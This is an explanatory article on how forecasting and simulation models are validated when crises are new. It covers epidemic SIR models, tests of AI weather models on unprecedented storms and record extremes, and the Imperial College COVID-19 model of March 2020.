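# Validating forecasting and simulation models in new crises

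## What model validation tests, and why a new situation weakens it

A forecasting or simulation model is a set of equations or rules, usually run on a computer, that uses what people know about a system to produce numerical estimates of how it may behave later. Weather services, health ministries, central banks and relief agencies use such models, and rely on them most in a crisis. Model validation means checking whether a model is good enough for its intended use, usually by running it and comparing its output with what actually happened. In a new crisis, such as the first weeks of an unfamiliar disease, there may be no suitable events to compare the output with, and the crisis keeps changing while officials act on that output.

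Timing alone causes much of the trouble. In *Facilitating simulation development for global challenge response and anticipation*, Groen, Suleimenova and colleagues (2023) describe their attempt to forecast where people fleeing the war in Syria would go. They had a prototype in 2016 and a general method in 2017, two years after Syrians had fled in large numbers. Timing is also a problem, though a smaller one, for a model that is ready when a crisis begins, because the observations that could test a forecast arrive only after someone has used it.

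### Terms

Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, found that some ecologists thought validation essential, some thought it impossible, and others held that a model can only be invalidated. Some of this disagreement is real, and some arises because people use "validation" to mean several different activities. The example of a model for planning hospital beds in an epidemic is enough to distinguish these activities.

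*Verification* means checking that the code correctly implements the model as described. If the written model has people infectious for five days but a programming error makes it six, verification should catch it. A model that passes can still be badly wrong about the disease. *Fitting* means choosing a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers such as the length of the infectious period, so that its output matches data. *Validation* means gathering evidence that the model is good enough for a stated use, such as deciding in March how many beds to open in April. The same model might be good enough for that but useless for predicting the date of the peak.

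A *retrospective test* compares a model's output with past events that its builders already knew. An *out-of-sample test* compares the output with data that nobody used to fit the model. A modeller with 20 weeks of hospital admissions might fit the model to the first 15 and compare its output with the last five. That is an out-of-sample test, but if the modeller had all 20 weeks of data while choosing the equations, it is also a retrospective test, and weaker than it looks. JASON's *Rare Events* (2009), a study of catastrophic terrorism by scientists who advise the US government, points out that this kind of split works only once. A modeller who looks at the result, improves the model and repeats the comparison is now using the test data to fit the model.

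A *forecast* predicts what will happen and includes all known uncertainty. A *scenario projection* describes what would happen if listed assumptions held, such as a peak of 900 hospital admissions a day if schools stay shut until June. If schools reopen in April instead, the actual admissions cannot by themselves show whether the projection was right. Bank stress tests also produce scenario projections.

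Forecasters usually express uncertainty as a *prediction interval*, a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability. *Coverage* is the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals. A forecaster whose 90% intervals have coverage near 90% has good *calibration*, meaning that the stated probabilities closely match how often the events happen. (Hydrologists often use "calibration" to mean fitting a model.) A wide enough interval will contain any outcome, so forecasters also use measures that penalise width, such as the interval score.

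### The assumption behind every held-out test

A model's average error on held-out data estimates its average error on further cases from the same source. This estimate is of E_P[L], the expected loss L under the process P that generated the held-out data. The user's decision, however, depends on E_Q[L], the expected loss under the process Q that will generate the next crisis. E_P[L] is a guide to E_Q[L] only to the extent that P and Q are alike in the ways that affect the model's errors. More data from P makes the estimate of E_P[L] more precise but doesn't show that P and Q are alike.

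The assumption is usually safe for tomorrow's weather. *Escape from model-land* (Thompson and Smith, 2019) calls such tasks "weather-like" because one forecasting system issues a forecast every six hours for years, and its users build up a large archive of forecasts and outcomes. Some emergencies are also weather-like. Thompson and Smith's work with a network of humanitarian organisations showed that forecasters could predict a heatwave in Pakistan with reasonable confidence several days ahead, early enough to release money and protect vulnerable people. "Climate-like" tasks have no such archive. The forecast may be made only once, such as a forecast of how the euro would respond if Greece left it, or the system may change so much before the question recurs that the old model no longer applies. By that standard, forecasting the course of a new epidemic is a climate-like task, even if the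 epidemic lasts only months.

A new crisis can make P and Q less alike simply because it has no predecessors. JASON's scientists noted that for such events there is little or no earlier data to extrapolate from or to evaluate a model with. Data for the model's inputs are often missing too. When Werner (2023), in *Simulation input modelling in the absence of historical data*, built a simulation of walk-through COVID-19 testing, no record existed of how many people turn up at such a test site. Werner asked the few available experts for estimates and combined them, using mathematical scoring rules to weight each expert.

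Conditions also change during a crisis. A virus mutates and doctors learn to treat it, so parameters fitted to March data describe only the conditions in March. Thompson and Smith worry most about what they call a Big Surprise, an event that the model cannot simulate. The macroeconomic models that many central banks used before 2007 left out the financial sector, so they may well have been unable to simulate a banking collapse. Adding the missing mechanism afterwards does not protect against other omissions. Software can at most warn users when the model's state enters a region for which there are no data.

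People who read a forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. If a projected shortage of hospital beds persuades a city to stay at home, the beds stay empty. Low admissions are then consistent with both a bad model and a good model whose forecast people acted on, so comparing the forecast with events tests the model and the public response together. In terrorism the effect is deliberate, since attackers study the defender's plans and work around them.

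The remaining difficulty is *non-identifiability*, which means that different parameter values or models fit the available data equally well. In an article on natural catastrophe models, the insurance broker WTW argues that a good match with the past is little reason to trust a model until someone has shown that no other plausible model would have matched it equally well. Early in an epidemic, nobody can rule out such alternatives.

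### Two epidemics with the same first month

The simplest standard model of an epidemic, the SIR model, divides a population of N people into S susceptible, I infectious and R recovered. Let β be the number of people one infectious person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible, and D the average infectious period in days. Then

dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − I/D

dR/dt = I/D

The reproduction number, written R0 at the start of an outbreak, is the average number of people infected by one infected person, here R0 = βD. At the start nearly everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the middle equation becomes dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D)I. Infections therefore grow exponentially at the rate r = β − 1/D. Multiplying by D and rearranging gives

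R0 = 1 + rD

Suppose infections are growing at 10% a day (r = 0.10). R0 is then 1.5 if the infectious period D is 5 days, and 2.0 if it is 10 days. The early data determine only r, which equals β − 1/D, so a short infection that spreads quickly (β = 0.3) and a longer one that spreads more slowly (β = 0.2) produce the same early curve.

They do not end in the same place. Dividing the equation for S by the equation for R removes time and leaves dS/dR = −R0·S/N. Integrate from the start, when S is nearly N and R is zero, to the end, when nobody is infectious any more. The result is S_end = N·exp(−R0·R_end/N). Write z for the share of the population finally infected, R_end/N. Everyone who is not in that share is still susceptible, so

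1 − z = exp(−R0·z)

Solving this by trial and error gives z = 0.583 for R0 = 1.5 and z = 0.797 for R0 = 2.0. The same early growth thus leads to about 58% of people infected in one case and about 80% in the other, a difference of more than two million infections in a country of 10 million. The choice of policy changes too. A lasting 40% cut in transmission lowers the reproduction number to 0.9 in the five-day case, so the outbreak dies away, but only to 1.2 in the ten-day case, so it keeps growing.

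A held-out test can't distinguish the two models, because both pass with the same score when fitted to the first three weeks of data and tested on the fourth. Even when 5% of the population has caught the disease, or half a million people in that country, growth has slowed to 8.5% a day in one model and 9.0% in the other. Ordinary reporting delays would hide that difference. Other evidence would distinguish the models, such as a study that follows patients and measures how long they can infect others.

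This example is an easy case because the two models share their equations and differ only in their parameters. *Structural uncertainty*, doubt about whether the equations and mechanisms are right at all, is harder to handle. The SIR model assumes that everybody mixes with everybody and nobody grows cautious, so a real epidemic may stop at neither 58% nor 80%. A modeller can put a range on an unknown infectious period, but Thompson and Smith observe that nobody knows how to put a sensible probability distribution over all the equations one might have written instead. They add that in chaotic systems, slightly wrong equations can in time lead to wildly wrong probabilities, even from perfect starting data. They call this the Hawkmoth Effect, by analogy with the butterfly effect. They also see no reason why an *ensemble*, which combines several models' outputs into one, should yield the right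 probabilities when every member is imperfect.

### What a handful of passes is worth

Suppose that crises do recur and that a model has a record. Its published intervals carry the label "90%", but their true coverage is 60%, so it is badly overconfident. Five independent crises come along. The chance that at least four of the five outcomes fall inside its intervals is

5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.337

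or about 34%. One time in three, this model comes out of five crises with a record that most people would call respectable. A model whose 90% intervals deserve the label does so 92% of the time. A record of four or more out of five is therefore about 2.7 times as probable from the sound model as from the overconfident one, and somebody who began with even odds between them should end up about 73% sure of having the sound one. That is some evidence, and rather little to stake a health service on. With 50 independent crises and the bar at 40 hits, the overconfident model would get through about 0.2% of the time, but no one will see 50 independent pandemics.

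One epidemic can yield 50 weekly forecasts in a year, but they are not independent tests. If the model has the wrong infectious period, that error affects every forecast. Forecasts issued a week apart, each for total admissions over the next four weeks, have three of those weeks in common, and a new variant can push a whole run of outcomes outside their intervals. If the hits and misses of any two weeks have a correlation ρ, then coverage measured over n forecasts is as uncertain as coverage measured over n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. For n = 50 and a modest ρ of 0.2, that comes to 4.6. A year of weekly forecasts would then provide about as much information as the five crises above, but only about one virus in one health system under one government.

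Weekly scores are still useful because it is easier to establish that a model fails than that it succeeds. Similarly, Thompson and Smith say that tests on the data used to fit a model may quickly show that it is inadequate but have little power to show that it is adequate.

### Why no test proves a model true

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) gave the classic statement of that asymmetry in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, published in *Science*. Their main examples came from hydrology and geochemistry, including the models used to argue that a proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada would be safe in the long term. They use "verify" to mean showing that something is true, which requires far more than checking the code, and they conclude that models of natural systems cannot be verified in this sense.

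Mathematicians can prove a theorem because it belongs to a closed system, in which everything has a fixed meaning and nothing outside can interfere. A groundwater model describes an open system. Geologists measure the properties of rock in small samples, while the model needs values for blocks that may be kilometres across, and the measurements themselves rest on further assumptions. When the output disagrees with observation, the fault may lie in the central hypothesis or in any of the supporting assumptions. Agreement is in a way less informative, because more than one model can produce the same output and two errors can cancel unnoticed. Concluding from a match that the model is true is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. It is like finding someone at home who promised to stay in if it rained, and concluding that it must be raining.

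Oreskes and colleagues sharply criticize the practice of fitting a model to half of the data and declaring it "verified" on the other half. The model typically fits the second half poorly, so the modeller adjusts the parameters again, and the second half becomes part of the fitting. They also cite a review of five follow-up studies of earlier predictions, in which none of the models had predicted the future accurately. Five published studies are too few to give a failure rate, but the reasons for failure are instructive. Either the modellers had misunderstood the system, or the system changed in a way they had not foreseen.

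On this view, a model can be confirmed only partly, and confirmation grows with the number and variety of successful comparisons. Models are mainly useful for challenging what people already believe and for showing where data are most needed.

One can accept every step of this and still think it proves too much, since it applies equally to the best theories in physics. That is roughly the reply of Sornette, Davis and colleagues, in *Algorithm for Model Validation*. Statisticians have long known that a test can fail to reject a hypothesis and can never establish it, and they carry on testing. The useful question is how much trust each test should add. Sornette and colleagues propose the rule

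V_posterior / V_prior = F(p, q; c_novel)

where V is trust in the model before and after a test, p is a grade for how well its prediction matched the observation, q is the reference grade for all the other models one might have used, and c_novel measures how far the test explored conditions that earlier tests had not. The simplest version is F = (p/q)^c_novel, and the factors from successive tests multiply. If p/q is 2, a near-repetition of an old test with c_novel = 0.1 raises trust by 7%, while a new kind of test with c_novel = 2 multiplies it by four.

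The rule gives the right answer for the two epidemics. The five-day and ten-day models match the held-out week equally well, so when each is the other's rival, p/q is 1 and F is 1. Passing the test therefore gives no reason to trust either model more.

For their worked cases Sornette and colleagues prefer a version in which success can add only so much:

F = [tanh(p/q + 1/c_novel) / tanh(1 + 1/c_novel)]⁴

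On their scale, a good match has p/q = 10 and a poor one 0.1, and c_novel is 1 for a marginally useful test and 100 for an important one. A good match multiplies trust in the model by 1.16 on a marginal test and by 2.9 on an important one. A poor match on an important test multiplies it by about 0.0004. Five marginal successes in a row therefore roughly double trust, but a single poor match on an important new test then cuts it to less than a thousandth of its starting level.

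The main example in Sornette and colleagues' paper is quantum mechanics, where seven tests, most of which checked predictions that looked absurd, raise trust by a factor of about 1,400. Physicists could set up those experiments, but nobody can set up a pandemic. For an epidemic model, the test with a high c_novel is the next epidemic, which is also when people need the answer. Sornette and colleagues admit that c_novel is a matter of expert judgement, that experts will differ, and that the hardest case is when the test conditions do not overlap with the conditions of use. The numbers should therefore not be taken as measurements. The way they rank tests still seems right, and it implies that modellers learn more by holding out the strangest events on record than by holding out a random fifth of the data.

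### Fitness to advise a decision

Lathrop and Ezell (2016), in *Validation in the Absence of Observed Events*, discuss how to validate models of terrorist attacks using weapons of mass destruction when there are no recorded events to compare them with. They reason that people compare models with events to find out how useful the models are for advising them, so without events, one should test the advice directly. They therefore define validation as a test of how useful a model is for advising those who manage the risk. The test covers whether the model captures how an attack begins and the sequence in which it unfolds, and whether it accounts for unanticipated scenarios and alternative chains of causes. Experience with nine such models also showed them where to look for problems, starting with overconfidence among the experts who supply the inputs.

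Bigelow and Davis (2003), in *Assessing the Validity of Uncertain Models*, a summary of research at the institute RAND, would keep the word "valid" but qualify it, as in "valid for exploratory analysis". Exploratory analysis means running a model across the whole range of uncertain assumptions, varying them together, and seeing which conclusions hold throughout. In the epidemic example, if the infectious period could be anywhere from 5 to 10 days, a 40% cut in transmission would not end the outbreak in every case, but a 55% cut would, since even with R0 = 2.0 the reproduction number falls to 0.9. A minister can use the 55% figure even if nobody knows the infectious period, provided that the SIR equations are roughly right.

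*Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model* (Hodges, 1991), a RAND paper, shows that a model known to be false can support a sound argument. The US Air Force's models of spare parts assumed that parts fail more predictably than they do. If a flexible repair system outperforms a rigid one even under that assumption, its advantage should be larger in reality.

The objection to this approach is that it can keep a model from ever being found wrong. Lathrop and Ezell's four tests examine what a model contains, and none of them compares its estimates with outcomes. A model could pass all four while putting the chance of an attack a hundred times too high. Ten years without an attack would not reveal the error, because such attacks are rare, and neither would an attack, because the model had allowed for one. Oreskes and colleagues saw the danger in the phrase "adequate for a given purpose",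 noting that when the purpose is to comply with a regulation, somebody still has to ask whether the regulation is adequate. JASON's scientists concluded that nobody can validate a predictive model of a rare event that has not occurred, and that "unvalidated models cannot be relied upon". They thought it misguided to relax the usual standards because the threat was urgent, and advised modellers to work on smaller pieces of the problem that they could test.

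That advice suits a research programme but is not much help to an official who has to decide within days. An official who sets the model aside must rely on personal judgement, which is usually no better tested. Lathrop and Ezell also require validation to rest on cues available in the observable world, which a critic can check. Hodges takes the most defensible position, that the standard for a model depends on how people use it. A model used to predict should be judged by how good its predictions are, while other uses, such as organising data or supporting an argument like the one about spare parts, call for other standards. A team that defends its model as an aid to thinking should therefore not present its central estimate to a minister as a forecast.

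Decision-makers sometimes need a number even when a model can't be well validated. Thompson and Smith use "model-land" to mean the imaginary world in which modellers judge simulations against other simulations and treat the frequencies in them as real probabilities. They see two ways out. One is repeated out-of-sample prediction, which is possible only for weather-like tasks. The other is for experts to say openly how far they think the model falls short of the world. Their example of the second is the 2013 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The panel took the range that contained the central 90% of the models' results for global temperature in 2100 and gave the real temperature only about a two-in-three chance of falling inside it. It moved more than 20 percentage points of probability outside the range on judgement alone. That judgement could be mistaken, but publishing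 the 90% unaltered would also have meant making a judgement, that the models' structure was perfect.

An expert's correction needs checking as much as a model does, and the check is most useful when users choose it in advance. A hospital that plans staffing from weekly forecasts could decide at the outset to stop relying on them if two or more of the next four outcomes fall outside the 90% intervals. A well-calibrated model would meet that condition about 5% of the time, and the overconfident model with 60% coverage would meet it about 52% of the time. Both figures are rough because they assume that the weeks are independent, which they are not.

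## AI weather models tested on storms stronger than any they were trained on

Weather researchers have a large enough archive to run an experiment that is impossible for pandemics. They can remove the most violent storms from the record, train a model on the rest, and test it on storms like the ones they removed. The result shows directly whether a model that scores well on ordinary held-out data, a test that assumes the future will resemble the archive, can also forecast storms stronger than any it was trained on.

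Conventional weather models solve physical equations for how air moves, heats up and carries moisture. A learned weather model has no such equations. It is a neural network, a very flexible function with millions of adjustable parameters. Its makers fit it to decades of past weather, its training data, until it can turn the state of the atmosphere at one moment into a good estimate of the state a few hours later. For FourCastNet, an early model of this kind, the rule is

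x(t + 6 hours) = M(x(t), θ)

where x is the state of the atmosphere, described by 20 variables such as wind and pressure across the globe, M is the network and θ its parameters. Feeding each output back in as the next input produces a forecast for days ahead. The physical equations hold just as well above a historical record as below it, but a learned model has only its examples. Tandon (2026), in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, quotes the statistician Sebastian Engelke as saying that such models are "relatively constrained to the range of this dataset".

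### Deleting the strong storms

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested FourCastNet on "gray swans", which are hurricanes or typhoons that are physically possible but stronger than any in the training data. The lower the air pressure at a tropical cyclone's centre, the stronger the storm. The training data covered 1979 to 2015 and came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model.

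Sun and colleagues deleted every snapshot in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). That removed roughly all storms of Category 3 and above on the five-point hurricane scale, and a quarter of the data. A model trained on the remainder might do badly just because it had less data, so they also made a control set of the same size by deleting other snapshots at random and keeping the strong storms. Two more sets left out strong storms in only one ocean basin, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. They trained five models on each of these four sets and five on the full archive, starting from different random parameters. Each of the 25 models took about a week to train on four high-end processors.

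The test cases were 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa in ERA5, roughly Category 5. For each training set, five models forecast every storm from 51 slightly different starting conditions, producing 5 × 51 × 20 = 5,100 forecasts.

The models trained without strong storms scored about as well as the others on ordinary weather, both globally and in the tropics. The paper's *Supporting Information* (2025) shows that they also did about as well on Category 1 and 2 storms, and at predicting the paths of the strongest storms. Someone choosing between the versions on the usual scores would have had no reason to reject them.

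The models trained without strong storms failed to predict how intense the strongest storms would become. Models trained on the full archive or the control set followed the fall in pressure fairly well, though they made the storms somewhat too weak. Without strong storms in training, the forecasts barely went below 980 hPa. When a forecast began after a storm's pressure had already fallen below 988 hPa, these models predicted that the storm would weaken. Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 miles per hour in a day in 2023, but all of these models' forecasts for it began with weakening and stayed above 980 hPa for five days. Such forecasts would have been falsely reassuring, and the close agreement between runs would have made them more convincing. A few runs for other storms reached 970 hPa, but only because the computation had become unstable and was about to break down.

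Checking whether the forecasts were physically plausible would not have caught the problem either. In a real cyclone, the pressure difference that pulls air inwards nearly balances the outward effects of the circling wind and the Earth's rotation. Sun and colleagues found that this balance failed near the storm centre in forecasts from both the good and the bad models.

The models whose training data lacked strong storms from only one basin did much better. They forecast that every test storm in that basin would intensify, and for many of them they forecast pressures well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, they did about as well as models trained on the full dataset. The Atlantic result is weaker evidence because it is based on four storms, and because Atlantic storms made up only about 9% of the deleted snapshots.

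Strong winter storms outside the tropics, by contrast, did not help the models forecast stronger tropical cyclones, even though these storms stayed in every training set and often have central pressures below 988 hPa. They draw their energy from the temperature difference between warm and cold air masses, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from condensing moisture. A model could therefore apply what it had learned to a new place, but not to a storm with a different mechanism. This suggests judging whether a past crisis is a fair test for the next one first by whether the same mechanism drives both, and only then by whether their numbers are similar.

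The experiment tests a way of building models rather than a model that a forecasting centre uses, since a working model is trained on all the strong storms available. Removing strong storms from the training data also left a wide gap, from 988 down to 970 hPa, and a real record-breaking storm might exceed earlier storms by less. Sun and colleagues expected other learned models to share the weakness because they learn in the same way, but they tested only FourCastNet, partly because it took little compute to train.

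### Record heat, cold and wind

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026; preprint August 2025) tested already trained models on real record-breaking weather. For each calendar month and each land grid cell outside Antarctica, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. They then collected every case in 2018 and 2020 that broke one of these records. There were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020 alone. These are far from independent, because one heatwave breaks records in many neighbouring cells.

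Over all weather, the learned models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi were mostly more accurate than HRES, the high-resolution physical forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES was more accurate at almost every forecast length. The learned models underestimated how hot, cold or windy the records were, and they forecast too few of them. The underestimate grew almost linearly with the margin by which an event broke the previous record.

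The size of the errors depends on which dataset the forecasts are scored against. Zhang and colleagues scored the learned models against ERA5, but scored HRES against ECMWF's own operational analysis, its best estimate of the weather when each forecast begins. This is standard practice, but ERA5 and the operational analysis disagree about many records. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid and scored every model against both datasets. The table gives typical (root-mean-square) errors for two-day-ahead forecasts of records identified from ERA5.

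| Type of record | Scored against | GraphCast | HRES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | ERA5 | 1.42 °C | 2.27 °C |
| Heat | ECMWF analysis | 1.40 °C | 0.87 °C |
| Cold | ERA5 | 2.00 °C | 2.51 °C |
| Cold | ECMWF analysis | 1.69 °C | 1.25 °C |
| Wind | ERA5 | 1.59 m/s | 1.35 m/s |
| Wind | ECMWF analysis | 1.51 m/s | 1.16 m/s |

For temperature, GraphCast has the smaller error against ERA5, which it was trained on, and HRES has the smaller error against ECMWF's analysis, which it starts from. For wind, HRES has the smaller error against both. GraphCast's errors are larger on records than on all weather, where they were 0.98 °C and 0.59 m/s against ERA5, and its wind error nearly triples. The choice of reference doesn't fully explain these results. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of GraphCast that its makers had adjusted to ECMWF's analysis, and HRES was still more accurate against that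 analysis.

The straight-line growth in the shortfall is weaker evidence of a ceiling than it looks. The three learned models aim to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose that the best possible forecast for a town tomorrow is a normal distribution with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation σ of 1 °C, and that the record is 39 °C. A perfect forecaster of averages says 38 °C. On the days when the temperature passes some threshold, the average shortfall is

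σ·φ(a) / (1 − Φ(a)), where a = (threshold − mean)/σ

and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. That comes to 1.5 °C for days above 39 °C, 2.4 °C for days above 40 °C and 3.3 °C for days above 41 °C. The shortfall grows almost in a straight line, even though nothing is wrong with the forecaster. Picking out the days that turned out extreme produces the pattern by itself. It doesn't explain why HRES fell short by less, though, since a single run drawn at random from the same distribution would have the same average shortfall.

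### Whether the weakness has narrowed

A fairer test is to check what probability a model gave the record beforehand. This is possible with newer learned models because they produce an ensemble, usually many slightly different runs of one model. The share of runs that break the record is the forecast probability. In June 2026, Zhang and Engelke said in *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events* (Dumé, 2026) that they suspected these models would have similar trouble. Two studies from October 2026 suggest that the models mostly don't have this trouble with temperature.

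Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, compared two learned ensembles with ECMWF's physical ensemble on heat over land in 2022. Three days ahead, the learned ensembles improved the Brier score for record temperatures by 21% and 24%. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the record was broken, 0 if not). Depending on the forecast length, 39% to 45% of the records were hotter than every run of the physical ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2, the better of the two learned ensembles. When London broke its temperature record in July 2022, every physical run was too cool even 12 hours ahead, while the learned ensembles gave substantial probability to temperatures near the one observed.

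The learned ensembles had a smaller advantage when checked against measurements from 5,778 weather stations. They missed 50% to 52% of station records entirely, while the physical ensemble missed 62% to 63%. Some of these records may also not have been new to WeatherNext 2. Wessel and colleagues counted records against the years up to 2017, but according to Van Velthoven and colleagues, the version of WeatherNext 2 in the 2022 archive had trained on data up to 2021.

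Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided that problem by counting from 1979 to 2021, and still found that four learned ensembles beat the physical one on heat and cold records, with all five scored against ERA5. In heat forecasts two days ahead, the learned ensembles' advantage on a score combining probability and severity grew from 18–34% at the old record to 55–62% at two local standard deviations beyond it. But only 28 cases went that far, and much of the gain came from fewer false alarms, because the physical ensemble forecast such heat about eight times as often as it occurred. On those 28 cases, WeatherNext 2 scored 18% worse than the physical ensemble. The results for extreme cold are more convincing, since all four learned ensembles did better on the events that happened. The wind results were mixed.

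A local record is also less novel to a model than the test cases Sun and colleagues created. No one had measured 40 °C in Britain before 2022, but the training data contain many afternoons that hot in other places, and the one-basin experiment suggests that a learned model can use them.

The improvement for cyclones is in forecasting where they go. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that the model behind WeatherNext 2 forecast location better than ECMWF's physical ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare in 2025. It still underestimated peak winds in the first days of a forecast, while the ensemble's average error stayed within 10%. The model's training data also included strong cyclones. Neither this study nor the two studies of records removed strong storms from the training data and retrained a newer model, so they don't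 overturn Sun and colleagues' main result. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) still describes unprecedented extremes as a fundamental limitation of learned models. That description now looks too broad for heat and cold, but about right for the peak strength of cyclones.

One proposed remedy is to add simulated extremes to the training data. Hurricane Fiona travelled north over the Atlantic in 2022. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the storm's starting conditions until, in a weather model, it turned west along a path like Hurricane Sandy's in 2012, with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. They suggest training data as one use for such storms. There is little evidence so far that this would help. Zhang and colleagues call the approach promising and cite Sun and colleagues' experiment, but the storms that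 improved the forecasts in that experiment were real, not simulated. A model trained on simulated storms also learns the simulator's errors, and testing it on more storms from the same simulator would not reveal them.

### What the method needs, and what it misses

The procedure is simple to copy. The modeller ranks past cases by how severe or unusual they were, removes the top of the list, refits the model and tests it on the removed cases. A control model is fitted after removing the same amount of data at random. An epidemic modeller with records of many outbreaks could hold out the largest ones, or every outbreak of one disease, because holding out a random sample of weeks would leave part of each outbreak in the fitting data.

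Few fields have enough data to withhold the most extreme events from training. Sun and colleagues had about 54,000 snapshots of the weather, four a day for 37 years, so they could discard a quarter of them and still train a good model of ordinary weather. A modeller who has records of five epidemics and withholds the worst for testing has only four to fit. A bad result might then show only that four were too few, and there would not be enough data for a control. Modellers in that position have to invent their test cases, as epidemiologists have done with synthetic outbreaks.

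The test also depends on how researchers define an extreme storm, and a larger archive would not remove that limit. Sun and colleagues ranked storms by pressure, and their 20 test cases included Typhoon Khanun of 2023. *Supporting Information* reports that leaving strong storms out of training did not make forecasts of the storms' paths less accurate. But *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) gives Khanun as an example of a rare sharp turn. Pangu-Weather forecasts such turns poorly, even though it beats physical models on typhoon paths overall. Testing how a model handles unfamiliar turns would require withholding storms by the shape of their path. Testing for a warmer climate would require a different experiment. *WIND* (2026) notes that learned models started from a warmer atmosphere tend to drift back towards the climate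 of their training data, which withholding strong cyclones would not reveal.

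## Imperial College's COVID-19 model of March 2020

In early 2020 there had been no recorded coronavirus pandemics, so nobody could withhold the worst ones from a model and then test it on them. The nearest precedent was the 1918 influenza pandemic, the last time the world had faced a new epidemic on this scale without a vaccine. On 16 March, *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), better known as Report 9, projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if nobody did anything to slow the virus.

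The Imperial College team's results had been informing British policy for some weeks before Britain locked down, a week after the team published its report. According to a University of Cambridge news article, people often cite the model as one of the main reasons for the lockdown. Because Britain locked down, nobody could observe the uncontrolled epidemic in which the model projected 510,000 deaths. Within a year, however, researchers had rerun the code, varied its inputs and compared the model with actual deaths.

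### How the simulation worked

The Imperial model was an individual-based simulation, meaning it kept a separate record for every simulated person instead of the SIR model's three totals. Its developers had built it years earlier to plan for pandemic influenza.

The program first created a simulated population. It used census data to set people's ages and households, and maps of population density to set where they lived. It then assigned people to schools and workplaces using data on class sizes, staffing, workplace sizes and commuting distances.

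Simulated people met others at home, school or work, and met strangers at random in the community, more often those who lived nearby. Each time an infectious person met a susceptible one, there was some chance of transmission. About a third of transmission took place in households, a third in schools and workplaces, and a third in the community. The team set the contact rate in schools at double the rate elsewhere to reproduce how many children had caught influenza in past pandemics.

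In the model, symptoms appeared an average of 5.1 days after infection, and people who developed symptoms became infectious 12 hours before onset. People who infected others did so an average of 6.5 days after their own infection. The team drew each person's infectiousness from a gamma distribution with mean 1 and shape 0.25, which gives the most infectious fifth of people about 80% of the total.

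The program then calculated who became seriously ill. In its simulation of Great Britain, 4.4% of infected people went to hospital, 30% of those needed critical care, and half of the critical-care patients died. The infection fatality ratio, the share of infected people who die, was 0.9% overall, ranging from 0.002% for children under 10 to 9.3% for people over 80.

The model simulated policies by changing contact rates. Under general social distancing, people cut their contacts in the community by 75% and at work by 25%, but had 25% more contact at home. Under household quarantine, half of the affected households stayed at home for 14 days, and their members had twice as much contact with one another.

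These inputs varied widely in quality. R0 was 2.4, based on the epidemic's early growth in Wuhan, and the team also tried values from 2.0 to 2.6. The fatality ratios came from a subset of Chinese cases, adjusted for the ages of the British population. The 30% came from a personal communication with a professor who drew on early reports from three countries, and the share of critical-care patients who died came from clinical opinion. Nobody had measured how many households would obey a quarantine against this disease, so the team assumed half would. To start the epidemic, they introduced infections from early January at a rate that doubled every five days, and scaled that rate until the model reproduced the roughly 20 deaths Britain had reported by 14 March.

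### What it projected

In the simulation without measures, 81% of people in both countries caught the virus, and daily deaths peaked after about three months. Estimating the death toll hardly required a simulation. If 81% of Great Britain's roughly 65 million people are infected and 0.9% of those infected die, there are roughly 475,000 deaths. The SIR formula for the final share infected gives 88% for R0 = 2.4, so including households, schools and commuting changed that share by only seven percentage points. Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020) similarly point out in *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019* that a disease that kills about 1% of those it infects will kill many hundreds of thousands in a susceptible population of 70 million.

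Comparing policies required the simulation. Ferguson and colleagues distinguished mitigation, which slows an epidemic but leaves the reproduction number above 1, from suppression, which pushes it below 1. The best mitigation policy combined isolation of people with symptoms, quarantine of their households and social distancing by people over 70. In the simulation, this policy still led to about 250,000 deaths in Great Britain and 1.1 to 1.2 million in the United States. Peak demand for critical care fell by two-thirds but remained at least eight times what hospitals could provide in an emergency.

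The next table gives their projected deaths in Great Britain over two years. In the model, general distancing and closures began when more than 100 new critical-care cases appeared in a week, and stopped when the weekly number fell to 25.

| Policy | R0 = 2.0 | R0 = 2.4 | R0 = 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No measures | 410,000 | 510,000 | 550,000 |
| Case isolation, household quarantine, general distancing | 47,000 | 87,000 | 110,000 |
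| Case isolation, general distancing, school and university closures | 9,900 | 19,000 | 26,000 |
| All four measures | 8,300 | 13,000 | 16,000 |

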